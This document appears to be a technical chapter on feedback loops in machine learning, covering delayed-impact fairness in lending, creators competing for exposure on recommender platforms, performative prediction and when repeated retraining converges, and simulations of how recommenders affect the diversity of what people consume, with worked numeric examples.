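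The practical lesson is to estimate $\Delta(x)$ before choosing a rule. A bank with a good estimate can skip the indirect rules and maximise the group's gain subject to a limit on lost profit, as Liu and colleagues suggest. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) present a training algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a harmful classifier below a user-set limit. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this type estimate delayed effects by reweighting later outcomes. These methods therefore require collecting those outcomes first, which can take years in lending.

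### Creators who compete for exposure

A creator's reward is usually an audience, and one creator's gain is often another's loss. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, call this an exposure game. Each of $n$ creators chooses an item $s_i$, an arrow of length 1 in the space of taste features. The probability that the system shows it to user $c$ is

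$$p_i(c) = \frac{e^{\,c^{\top}s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,c^{\top}s_j/\tau}}$$

and each creator tries to maximise the average of this over all users. The symbol $\tau$ now stands for the temperature, which controls how widely the system spreads exposure. Near zero, the best match gets everything. At high temperatures every item gets a similar share.

In an example with four musicians and equal numbers of jazz and metal fans, the temperature determines whether the musicians specialise. A pure jazz track scores 1 with jazz fans and 0 with metal fans, while an even blend scores 0.71 with both. If all four make blends, each gets 25% of the exposure. At a temperature of 0.1, a musician who switches to pure jazz gets 86% of the exposure to jazz fans and almost none to metal fans, or 43% overall. Each musician therefore has a reason to specialise, and the outcome is stable when two musicians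 are near each extreme. At a temperature of 1, a musician who makes the same switch gets 31% of the exposure to jazz fans and 14% to metal fans, or 22.5% overall, so all four keep making blends.

Hron and colleagues prove more generally that, at high enough temperatures, making the item that suits the average user is close to the best any creator can do. Exploration added to increase variety can therefore reduce it, but this result applies only to exploration that flattens the whole ranking. If the system instead fills a random 5% of places with items drawn uniformly, every creator gets the same share of those places whatever they make, and the relative rewards of jazz and blends don't change.

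Whether creators specialise also depends on production costs. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2022), creators can make longer arrows, which represent higher quality, at a cost equal to the length raised to the power $\beta$. To give both jazz and metal fans a value of $v$, a blend needs a length of $\sqrt{2}\,v$, so it costs $2^{\beta/2}v^{\beta}$, while two specialists would cost $2v^{\beta}$ in total. The blend is therefore cheaper only if $\beta$ is below 2. In the paper's analysis of MovieLens ratings, specialisation became more likely as the recommender used more taste features.

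These models therefore predict that creators will make similar items when exposure is spread widely, the resources needed to make an item rise slowly with its quality, and the system represents taste in little detail. They predict specialisation under the opposite conditions. The models assume that creators know how the system represents users and can place an item anywhere in that representation. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that full control is their least realistic assumption, though they think popular YouTube creators gain some control by trial and error. There may also be no stable outcome, in which case creators could keep changing their output indefinitely.

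Hron and colleagues propose using the game as an audit before launch, by training the recommender on real ratings and then calculating what creators would make for it. They did this with data from MovieLens and the music site LastFM, and more exploration again led to more uniform content. Krauth (2022) reports in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* that a recommender with 50 taste features favoured films that suited men better than women. Such an audit can flag a bad incentive, but real creators may not follow it.

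A platform may also use exposure to reward creators for their work. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that, even with complete information, an advertising-funded platform does best by recommending some items that viewers would be better off not watching, because the audience encourages their creators to produce more. A feed may therefore contain poor videos even when the ranker has estimated their quality correctly.

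### Evidence that ranking changes supply

The field evidence that Hron and colleagues cite is much more limited than the theory. Facebook changed its main feed in 2018. Hagey and Horwitz reported in 2021 that the head of BuzzFeed had warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive content, and that negative political messaging had increased in Poland. These accounts come from people with a stake in the feed, and Hron and colleagues give no comparison group or effect size. The accounts make it plausible that publishers responded, but they don't provide a number to use in a model.

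*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argues that research has concentrated too much on viewers. In Clementson's view, ranking rewards some messages and people learn what spreads, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. He begins with two experiments on viewers. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X did shift some opinions. His claim about the supply of misinformation is an argument that neither experiment tests, though it is reasonable because a null result for viewers leaves the question of supply open.

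### Why viewer tests miss it

The X experiment shows why creators' responses are hard to estimate. *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* (The News Minute) describes how researchers assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Both groups saw posts from the same platform, and the people writing those posts had no reason to adapt to what a few thousand readers saw. *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (AdNews, 2026) reports a test that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 users and found no measurable effect on beliefs. Those sources also had no reason to adapt, because they kept the rest of their audience.

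Suppose a new ranker favours angry videos. A creator who switches to making them gets 50% more views from people with the new ranker and 10% fewer from people with the old one. In a test on 1% of viewers, a creator who switched would lose 9.4% of their views. Switching increases total views only when more than about 17% of viewers have the new ranker. A test on 1%, 5% or even 15% of viewers would therefore show no change in what creators make, but after a full launch they would all have a reason to switch.

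If some creators did switch early, viewers in both groups could see their new videos, so comparing the groups would miss any change common to both. Hron and colleagues add that creators often take time to adapt, so the test may end before they have adapted.

### Detecting a change in supply

The first step is to measure what people upload separately from what the system shows. An analyst can draw a random sample of uploads each month, without weighting by views, and label them all by the same standard. If the share of angry videos rises, tracking the same accounts over time helps show whether calm creators started making angry videos or left while angry ones joined, as in the cycling example.

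Running both rankers on both sets of uploads separates the effect of the ranker from that of supply. Suppose the old ranker gives angry videos 20% of places when applied to last year's uploads, while the new ranker gives them 30% with last year's uploads and 45% with this year's. Ten points of the increase then come from the ranker and 15 from the change in uploads. Running the old ranker on this year's uploads would show whether the effect of supply depends on which ranker is in use. A ranker's scores are less reliable for kinds of video missing from its training data.

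This calculation doesn't show that the ranker caused the change in uploads, because an election could also make creators angrier. To test whether the ranker caused it, the platform can launch the ranker in some countries or language communities before others, and compare creators whose audiences mostly have it with creators whose audiences mostly don't. The countries or communities should be ones where creators and viewers mainly interact with each other. There may be only a few dozen, so small effects will be hard to detect.

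Randomising creators instead gives many more units, but the creators compete for the same viewers. If a random half get a ranking bonus for longer videos and start making them, that is good evidence that creators respond to the bonus. Their extra views don't reliably predict what would happen if every creator got the bonus, because some of those views would otherwise have gone to the other half.

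## Working out where repeated retraining leads

Users, creators and borrowers may all respond to a model at once. To work out where retraining leads, an analyst needs to know what data each possible model would produce when all of them respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a function called the distribution map, which takes a model's parameters $\theta$ and gives $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a forecast of light traffic draws drivers to a road and congests it.

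The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on record $z$. The model appears twice because it affects both the data and the errors on those data. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. Ordinary retraining takes the data that the current model $\theta_k$ produced and finds the best fit to them, as if they would stay the same:

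$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns it unchanged.

### A topic and the demand it creates

Suppose a feed gives a topic prominence $\theta$, and people want the topic a little more when they see more of it, so that demand is $z = 1 + 0.25\theta$. The loss is

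$$\ell(z;\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - \theta z$$

The term $\theta^2/2$ is the penalty for the space the topic takes from others, and $\theta z$ is the engagement the topic brings. A lower loss is better.

Each round of retraining treats demand as fixed. The best prominence would then equal demand, so each round sets prominence to the last measured demand. Starting from a prominence of 1, successive rounds give 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328. Prominence eventually settles at 4/3, where the loss is about −0.89.

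A prominence of 2 would do better. Demand would rise to 1.5 and the loss would be −1, the lowest possible. But if the platform deployed this model and kept retraining, it would cut prominence to 1.5, then to 1.375, and end up back at 4/3. Repeated retraining therefore leads away from the optimal model to a stable one with a higher loss.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes learning, or fitting current conditions, from steering, or moving conditions to where the loss is lower. Going from 4/3 to 2 raises the loss on existing data by 0.22, but the resulting rise in demand lowers the loss by 0.33. Retraining takes into account only the 0.22 increase, not the reduction from higher demand.

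The sequence of retrained models does not show whether a better model exists. With the squared error $(\theta - z)^2/2$ as the loss, retraining would produce the same models, but 4/3 would be optimal as well as stable. The two losses differ by $z^2/2$, which has no effect on retraining because retraining treats demand as given.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion.

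- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25.
- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record changes by one unit. The slope here is $\theta - z$, so $\beta$ is 1.
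- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the least amount by which that slope rises for each unit of $\theta$. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and here it is also 1.

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

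In the example, each round cuts the distance to 4/3 to a quarter of what it was.

The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, $\theta$ and $\varphi$. Call the retrained models $G(\theta)$ and $G(\varphi)$. The two sets of data are at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\varphi\|$ apart, so the slope of the average loss at any given point differs between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta\|\theta-\varphi\|$. At $G(\varphi)$ the slope on $\varphi$'s data is zero, because $G(\varphi)$ is the best fit to those data. The slope there on $\theta$'s data is therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta\|\theta-\varphi\|$. Strong convexity means that this slope is also at least $\gamma$ times the distance from $G(\varphi)$ to $G(\theta)$, the best fit to $\theta$'s data. Putting the two limits together gives

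$$\gamma\,\|G(\theta)-G(\varphi)\| \le \varepsilon\beta\,\|\theta-\varphi\|$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, so every starting point leads to the same place.

Convergence can still take too long to matter. Closing 99% of the gap takes at most four rounds when the ratio is 0.25, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. With monthly retraining, 459 rounds would take 38 years. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the bound is tight, meaning that some systems do converge this slowly.

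The condition is based on the worst pair of models, so a system that fails it may still settle. But Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, suppose the loss is a straight line, $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and an outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$. A sloped line is lowest at one end, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, unless it starts at exactly zero.

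### Runaway and alternation

If demand is $1 + 1.2\theta$ instead, the ratio is 1.2. Starting from 1, retraining gives 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and prominence keeps growing. The stable value is −5, but a feed can't give a topic negative prominence, and retraining moves prominence away from it. If the feed caps prominence at 10, the sixth retraining reaches the cap and every later one stays there.

Engineers can make retraining settle by adding a penalty on large values, which raises $\gamma$. A penalty of $0.25\theta^2$ brings the ratio down to 0.8, and prominence settles at 3.33. With a penalty half as large, prominence still settles, but at 20, so the outcome depends more on the engineers' choice of penalty than on what users want.

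Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose a school predicts a pupil's risk of dropping out and helps the pupil if the prediction is above ½. In an extreme case based on an example by Perdomo and colleagues, pupils stay if they get help and leave otherwise. A prediction of 0 means no help, so the pupil leaves and retraining changes the prediction to 1. The next pupil gets help and stays, so retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A prediction of ½ gives the lowest squared error, although it never matches the outcome.

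The jump at ½ rules out a stable prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell a 1954 argument, made by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon, that some prediction must come true if the outcome changes continuously with it. On a graph of outcome against prediction, both running from 0 to 1, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Decisions based on cut-offs can make the outcome jump, which breaks the curve.

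Alternation also happens with smooth responses if people tire of what they see. If demand is $3 - 1.2\theta$, retraining from 1 gives 1.8, 0.84 and 1.99, and the swings keep widening. Khorsandi and colleagues propose training on the data from the last two rounds together. In this example, the sequence becomes 1.8, 1.32, 1.13, 1.53 and 1.40, and settles near 1.36. With demand of $1 + 1.2\theta$, pooling slows the growth in prominence, but prominence still grows without limit. Their general guarantee is modest, raising the ratio at which retraining is sure to converge from 1 to about 1.155, using a measure of sensitivity based on predictions instead of parameters.

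### Why a stable model can be hard to find

If the response is continuous and the parameters are bounded, at least one stable model exists for any convex loss, even when retraining never reaches it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that finding a stable model can be intractable once the ratio is slightly above 1. The problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known.

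This holds even for a quadratic loss like the one in the topic example, with many topics and demand that depends linearly on prominence. The difficulty comes from the limits on prominence. Each topic's prominence may end up at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, so 50 topics have $3^{50}$ combinations, and no known method reliably avoids searching an enormous number of them. When demand can follow any continuous curve of limited steepness, the number of deployments needed can also grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

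These are worst-case results about responses constructed for the proofs, so a particular platform may be much easier to analyse. But unless every PPAD problem can be solved quickly, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a single stable model quickly for every population.

### Mixing models at random

Farina and Perdomo (2026) get round this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the organisation pick a model at random for each prediction. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

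They obtain such mixtures from no-regret algorithms, which choose a model each round, observe the result and update. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same records:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta)$$

An algorithm has no regret if $\text{Regret}_T/T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, even when an opponent picks each record after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of the $T$ models produced by such an algorithm is stable to within $\text{Regret}_T/T$, on average over the records drawn.

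The proof compares the mixture with any rival model on the pooled data. The mixture's excess loss is the average, over all rounds, of the expected difference in loss between $\theta_t$ and the rival. The proof then replaces each expected difference with the difference observed on that round's record. The algorithm chose $\theta_t$ before that record arrived, so the errors from this replacement average out to zero. The average observed difference is at most $\text{Regret}_T/T$. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because the no-regret guarantee holds even against a hostile opponent.

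For strongly convex losses, retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm. In the school example, it gives predictions of 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½ and ⅗, which approach ½. After 100 rounds, the best single prediction could beat the mixture by at most 0.056, compared with a loss of about 0.25. An equal mixture of 0 and 1 would not be stable, because its loss is 1 and a constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

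The school would pick one of the stored models at random for each pupil, and the pupil would respond to that model's prediction. Two identical pupils could therefore get predictions of ½ and ⅗, and only the second would get help. Each model may also be badly wrong about the pupils it is used for, since every pupil with a prediction of ½ leaves. The mixture is stable only because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the pooled data.

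The definition also assumes that the data produced by one model do not depend on the other models in the mixture. This is reasonable for a pupil who gets a single prediction, but less so for creators, who adapt to the whole audience and so respond to all of the models together.

The number of deployments is another obstacle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release only a few dozen models a year. For convex losses, their new method finds a mixture with error $\delta$ in roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, a model with ten parameters would need about 70 deployments to reach an error of 0.001, compared with about a million under the standard guarantee for online gradient descent.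 A ranker with a million parameters would need about seven million deployments to reach the same error, so the method suits only small models. They also prove that averaging the parameters of such a mixture gives a single stable model if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma \le 1$.

### Populations that remember

In the basic theory, a population responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out. Listeners do not behave like this, because their tastes also reflect last year's recommendations. Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the data move only part of the way towards the new distribution in each round:

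$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the original topic example, prominence still settles at 4/3, but closing 99% of the gap takes 60 rounds instead of four. In the runaway example, prominence rises from 1 to 1.37 after three rounds of retraining, compared with 5.37 without memory. Such slow growth is easy to mistake for stability. An analyst who raises prominence by one unit and measures demand after one round will find an increase of 0.12 and may conclude that the ratio is far below 1. The full increase is 1.2, but 90% of it takes 22 rounds to appear.

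Data that the model doesn't influence have the opposite effect on the long-run result. Farina and Perdomo also describe a model by Lee and Zrnic in which part of the data comes from a source unaffected by predictions. If 40% of the measured demand in the runaway example came from such a source and stayed at 1, the overall sensitivity would be 0.72 and prominence would settle at about 3.6.

No-regret algorithms still give a guarantee, though a weaker one, when people's behaviour depends on past models as well as the current one. Farina and Perdomo prove that no fixed model would have done much better than the algorithm's sequence of models on the data that the sequence produced. If the organisation had used a different model from the start, however, its users might have developed different tastes and produced different data. Chance events early on can also have permanent effects. In the urn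 model of predictive policing, they determine the long-run split of patrols when crime rates are equal, so the same rule can lead to different data each time it is run.

Convergence is harder to guarantee when several organisations retrain on shared users. An earlier condition for this case, cited by Farina and Perdomo, requires the square root of the sum of the organisations' squared ratios to be below 1. Four platforms with a ratio of 0.5 each would fail it, although each would converge alone. Farina and Perdomo show that a stable mixture still results if every platform uses a no-regret algorithm, but it is a mixture of the platforms' joint choices, so no platform could produce it alone.

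### What stability is worth

Engineers can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, refitting, and seeing whether the new model does noticeably better on held-out records. If it doesn't, the current model is stable, and they have no reason based on these data to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because a better model may exist even when the data show no need for one.

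Suppose a lender charges a group of borrowers the normal interest rate if it expects at most 20% of them to default, and a higher rate otherwise. At the normal rate 10% default, and at the higher rate 30% do. A model that predicts 10% is accurate and stays the same when retrained, and so is a model that predicts 30%. A lender using the second model would see its forecast confirmed every year, while two in ten borrowers defaulted because of the higher rate.

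A stable model can even be the worst one available. Suppose nobody wants a topic they never see, and demand is $z = 0.75\theta$. The ratio is 0.75, so retraining converges. Prominence falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42, and continues toward zero, where the topic disappears. Each cut is the right response to the latest data. But the loss at prominence $\theta$ is $-0.25\theta^2$, so any prominence above zero would have given a lower loss than the stable value of zero.

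Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. In the original topic example, with prominence capped at 3, this limit is 1.5 and the actual distance is 0.67. For the vanishing topic, with a cap of 1, the limit is also 1.5, which is larger than the whole range of choices. The result is therefore reassuring only when people respond weakly.

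Even the optimal model is optimal only for the chosen loss. In the topic example, that loss rewards engagement whether or not users are better off.

### Looking for the optimum

An analyst can't establish that a model is optimal from its data alone, because those data don't include what other models would have produced. Searching for the optimum requires more information, which the analyst can get in several ways.

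| Approach | What it does | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local trials | Deploys slightly different models and follows the improvement | The loss after each deployment | It can stop at a local best |
| Guided search | Rules out models using data from those already tried | An upper limit on sensitivity | It is slow with many parameters |
| Response model | Fits a formula for the distribution map and calculates the optimum | Data from varied models, and a formula of the right form | More data won't correct a wrong formula |

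At the stable prominence of 4/3, an estimate from existing data would have the loss getting slightly worse with a move to 1.4. A local trial at 1.4 would show the loss improving from −0.889 to −0.910. Small steps like this work here because the performative risk has a single valley. Perdomo and colleagues show that the risk can have a different shape even when retraining converges, in which case small steps may lead to a poor result.

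Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that guided search works because a deployment reveals a whole distribution of data. Using data collected at a prominence of 4/3, the platform can calculate that a prominence of 0.5 would have a loss of −0.54 if demand stayed the same. With a sensitivity of at most 0.25, the change in demand could lower this loss by no more than 0.10, so the platform can rule out 0.5 without trying it.

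A response model is the fastest way to find the optimum, but errors in the model can lead to a much worse result. If demand is $1 + a\theta$ and $a$ is below 0.5, the optimum is $1/(1-2a)$. An analyst who estimates $a$ as 0.35 when it is really 0.25 will choose a prominence of 3.33, with a loss of −0.56, much worse than the stable model's −0.89. An estimate of 0.15 gives a prominence of 1.43 and a loss of −0.92, so underestimating the response is safer here than overestimating it. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derive confidence intervals for optima calculated this way, which would show how far off the chosen prominence might be.

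### Estimating sensitivity and spotting drift

Engineers can calculate smoothness and strong convexity from the loss, but sensitivity depends on people's behaviour. In their test, a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues used real borrowers' records but chose how strongly the borrowers responded to the model.

The most direct way to estimate how sensitive demand is to prominence is to run two versions of the system. Suppose a platform gives a topic prominence 1 for 10,000 users and 1.5 for another 10,000, and measures average demand of 1.25 in the first group and 1.375 in the second. The estimated sensitivity is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. If demand varies between users with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.31. If the two versions had differed by only 0.1 in prominence, the interval around the same estimate would have run from about −0.03 to 0.53.

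Such a test misses the response of creators, so the analyst also needs comparisons between whole communities. The test should run long enough for slow responses to appear. Even then, it measures only the response to switching between two particular models, while the theorem depends on the largest response across all pairs of models. A measured ratio above 1 is therefore a warning, but a ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee convergence.

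Past data can help if the organisation logged its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that models the outcome using the prediction as an extra input. This works if the predictions were partly random, or if they came in coarse steps, so that similar people got different predictions. If the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of a person's features, the data may not be enough to separate its effect from that of the features.

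To see where retraining is heading, engineers can keep every model, score the same set of cases with each, and calculate the ratio of each round's change to the previous round's. The table shows this ratio for four responses, each starting from a prominence of 1.

| Demand | Changes in prominence | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + 0.25\theta$ | +0.25, +0.06, +0.02 | 0.25 | Settles |
| $1 + 1.2\theta$ | +1.20, +1.44, +1.73 | 1.2 | Runs away |
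| $3 - 0.8\theta$ | +1.20, −0.96, +0.77 | −0.8 | Swings, then settles |
| $3 - 1.2\theta$ | +0.80, −0.96, +1.15 | −1.2 | Swings more and more widely |

If the ratio $r$ of each change to the previous one is steady and between −1 and 1, the predicted end point is the latest value plus the latest change times $r/(1-r)$. For the values 1, 1.25 and 1.3125, $r$ is 0.25 and the predicted end point is $1.3125 + 0.0625 \times 0.25/0.75$, or 1.333, which is where that system settles.

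Real sequences are noisier. Zhang and colleagues show that the uncertainty in a retrained model includes sampling errors carried over from earlier rounds. If each round adds an independent error of typical size $s$, the model will vary around its stable value by about $1.03s$ when the ratio is 0.25 and by about $2.3s$ when it is 0.9. A system with a ratio near 1 can therefore stay away from its stable value for many rounds without diverging.

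Outside events can also cause changes that look like drift from retraining. To check for this, a platform can stop retraining in a few communities and continue in similar ones. If demand for a topic keeps rising at the same pace in both, retraining is probably not the cause. If demand levels off where the model is frozen and keeps rising elsewhere, the feedback loop is the likely cause.

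## Simulating the loop over months and years

The formulas for retraining work when an analyst can write down how demand responds to a model. Analysts can rarely do this for a large platform, where thousands of people choose among thousands of items and each choice changes the next model. A simulation instead computes the cycle one step at a time. It can also rerun the same years with one thing changed, which nobody can do on a live platform.

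### The procedure

Building a simulation involves six choices.

1. **Starting data.** These can be real records, or synthetic users whose tastes the analyst knows exactly.
2. **User choice.** A rule says what a user picks from a recommended list, and what the same user picks without one.
3. **Adoption rate.** This is the probability that a user follows the recommendations.
4. **Retraining schedule.** The analyst decides how often to refit the model and how far back its data go.
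5. **Comparison.** At least one run leaves out the loop or part of it.
6. **Outcome measures.** The analyst fixes these before looking at results.

The program then adds each day's choices to the log and retrains the recommender at the end of each simulated week or month. Repeating the run with different random numbers shows how much of the result is due to chance.

The effect a simulation can measure depends on the baseline run it is compared with. Comparing it with a run in which nobody follows the recommendations measures the effect of recommending, while a baseline in which the model is trained only once isolates the effect of retraining.

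The most common outcome measure is the Gini coefficient. If $w_i$ is the number of times people chose item $i$, out of $n$ items with an average of $\bar w$ choices each, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|w_i-w_j|}{2n^2\,\bar w}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item gets the same number of choices and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. If all purchases are split equally among 20 of 1,000 items, it is 0.98. The collective Gini covers everyone's purchases together, and the individual Gini covers one person's purchases among the items that person has bought. For both, a higher value means less diversity.

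The individual Gini measures how evenly a listener's plays are spread across the artists they hear, regardless of how many artists that is. Someone who plays two artists ten times each has a Gini of 0. Someone who plays one favourite 20 times and 19 other artists once each has a Gini of 0.46, despite hearing ten times as many artists.

The overlap between two users is the number of items both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose (the Jaccard index). Two people with ten items each and five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Simulations can also count the items that nobody has chosen for some time.

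### Early results on synthetic users and films

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. The recommender trained either once, after 50 steps, or at every step after the first ten. They compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes. After a single training, the extra overlap was small and soon faded. With repeated training it kept growing, even though users' tastes never changed, and users got no more value from what they chose.

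The rule for how users choose items has a large influence here. A simulated user multiplies each item's value by the item's rank to the power −0.8, so the tenth-ranked item must be worth 6.3 times as much as the first to be equally likely to be chosen. Chaney and colleagues report that the results held for other rank effects.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, every user picked a film from a recommended list, and the simulation added it to the user's record with a simulated rating. With all three recommenders they tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the lists covered fewer different films. The records of women, who made up 28% of users, moved further from their starting point than those of men.

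Some of that difference arises because the women had rated fewer films than the men, 144 on average compared with 174, so each added film shifted a woman's record more. Users also could not choose a film outside the list. Mansoury and colleagues also argue formally that popularity bias must grow, but they assume that the recommended films are more popular than the films in the data in every round, which is most of what they set out to prove.

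### Two years of Amazon and Last.fm

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses records of repeated purchases and listening, and lets users ignore the recommender. The Amazon data come from volunteers who shared their purchase histories. After filtering, these data cover 1,021 people and 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories such as coffee. The Last.fm data cover 366 listeners and 9,254 artists.

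Barlacchi and colleagues used the first six months of each dataset to train and tune eight recommenders. They then simulated 24 months of use, retraining the recommenders at the end of each month. Every simulated user made as many choices each day as the real person did. With a probability equal to the adoption rate, the user chose from a list of 20 recommended items, favouring those with high scores. Otherwise, the user chose from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% items they had never tried. The researchers ran the simulation five times for each recommender at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

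On Amazon, recommendations generally concentrated demand. The largest increase came from SpectralCF, which looks for patterns in the network linking users to items. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini at the end of the run was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. The average overlap between users more than doubled with SpectralCF and two other recommenders, BPR and DCN-V2.

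On Last.fm, the collective Gini changed little with adoption and was often highest at intermediate rates. Overlap rose by 15% at most. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the milder result to sparser data, where listeners share fewer artists to begin with. The most popular artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them.

The accuracy tests that Barlacchi and colleagues ran before the simulation suggest a simpler reason for much of the Amazon result. In those tests, SpectralCF had an item coverage of 1.7%, which would mean its top-ten lists across all users contained only about 25 of the 1,448 items. DCN-V2 and BPR had the next lowest coverage, at 4% and 7%, while the other five ranged from 39% to 71%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57%.

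A recommender with such short lists concentrates demand even if it is never retrained. Suppose a fixed list contains 20 of 1,000 items, and people who ignore it choose evenly among all 1,000. The collective Gini is then 0.98 times the adoption rate, so it rises linearly from 0 to 0.98 as adoption increases. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR also produced a roughly linear rise. Barlacchi and colleagues did not include a recommender that trains only once, so the increase from 0.71 to 0.95 combines the effects of recommending and retraining.

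### Why individual diversity seems to rise and fall

Some earlier studies found that recommenders make each person's consumption more diverse but everyone's combined consumption less diverse, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Barlacchi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared adoption rates at the end of the simulation, especially on Last.fm, where individual Gini fell sharply as adoption rose, meaning that individual diversity increased. But within each adoption rate, individual Gini rose steadily over the 24 months in both datasets, so individual diversity fell.

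The following invented numbers show how both can be true.

| Individual Gini | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Everybody follows recommendations | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the last column, people who follow recommendations have more even habits than people who don't. In both rows, habits become less even over time. Following recommendations affects how even people's habits are, but has little effect on how quickly they become less even.

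Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in diversity illusory and conclude that the loop gradually narrows what people consume. But diversity also declines when nobody follows the recommender, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. Comparing simulation runs at the same date isolates the effect of recommendations, which in this example lower the individual Gini by 0.10 throughout.

Two features of the set-up could produce the decline without a recommender. One is the rule for independent choices, which draws users with concentrated habits more strongly to popular items, so concentration can reinforce itself. With the rule's randomness setting at 1, and leaving aside random noise and a bonus for rare items, a user with a Gini of 0.5 is 3.2 times as likely to choose an item with 99 past purchases as one with nine, and a user with a Gini of 0.7 is five times as likely.

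The other is the measure, which can rise while habits stay the same if it covers a user's whole history, as its definition implies. For example, a user might buy coffee half the time and divide the rest equally among four other items. After one coffee and one other item, the Gini is 0. After two coffees and two different other items it is 0.17, and after four coffees and one of each other item it is 0.30. Calculating the Gini separately for each month, with the same number of purchases each time, would remove this effect.

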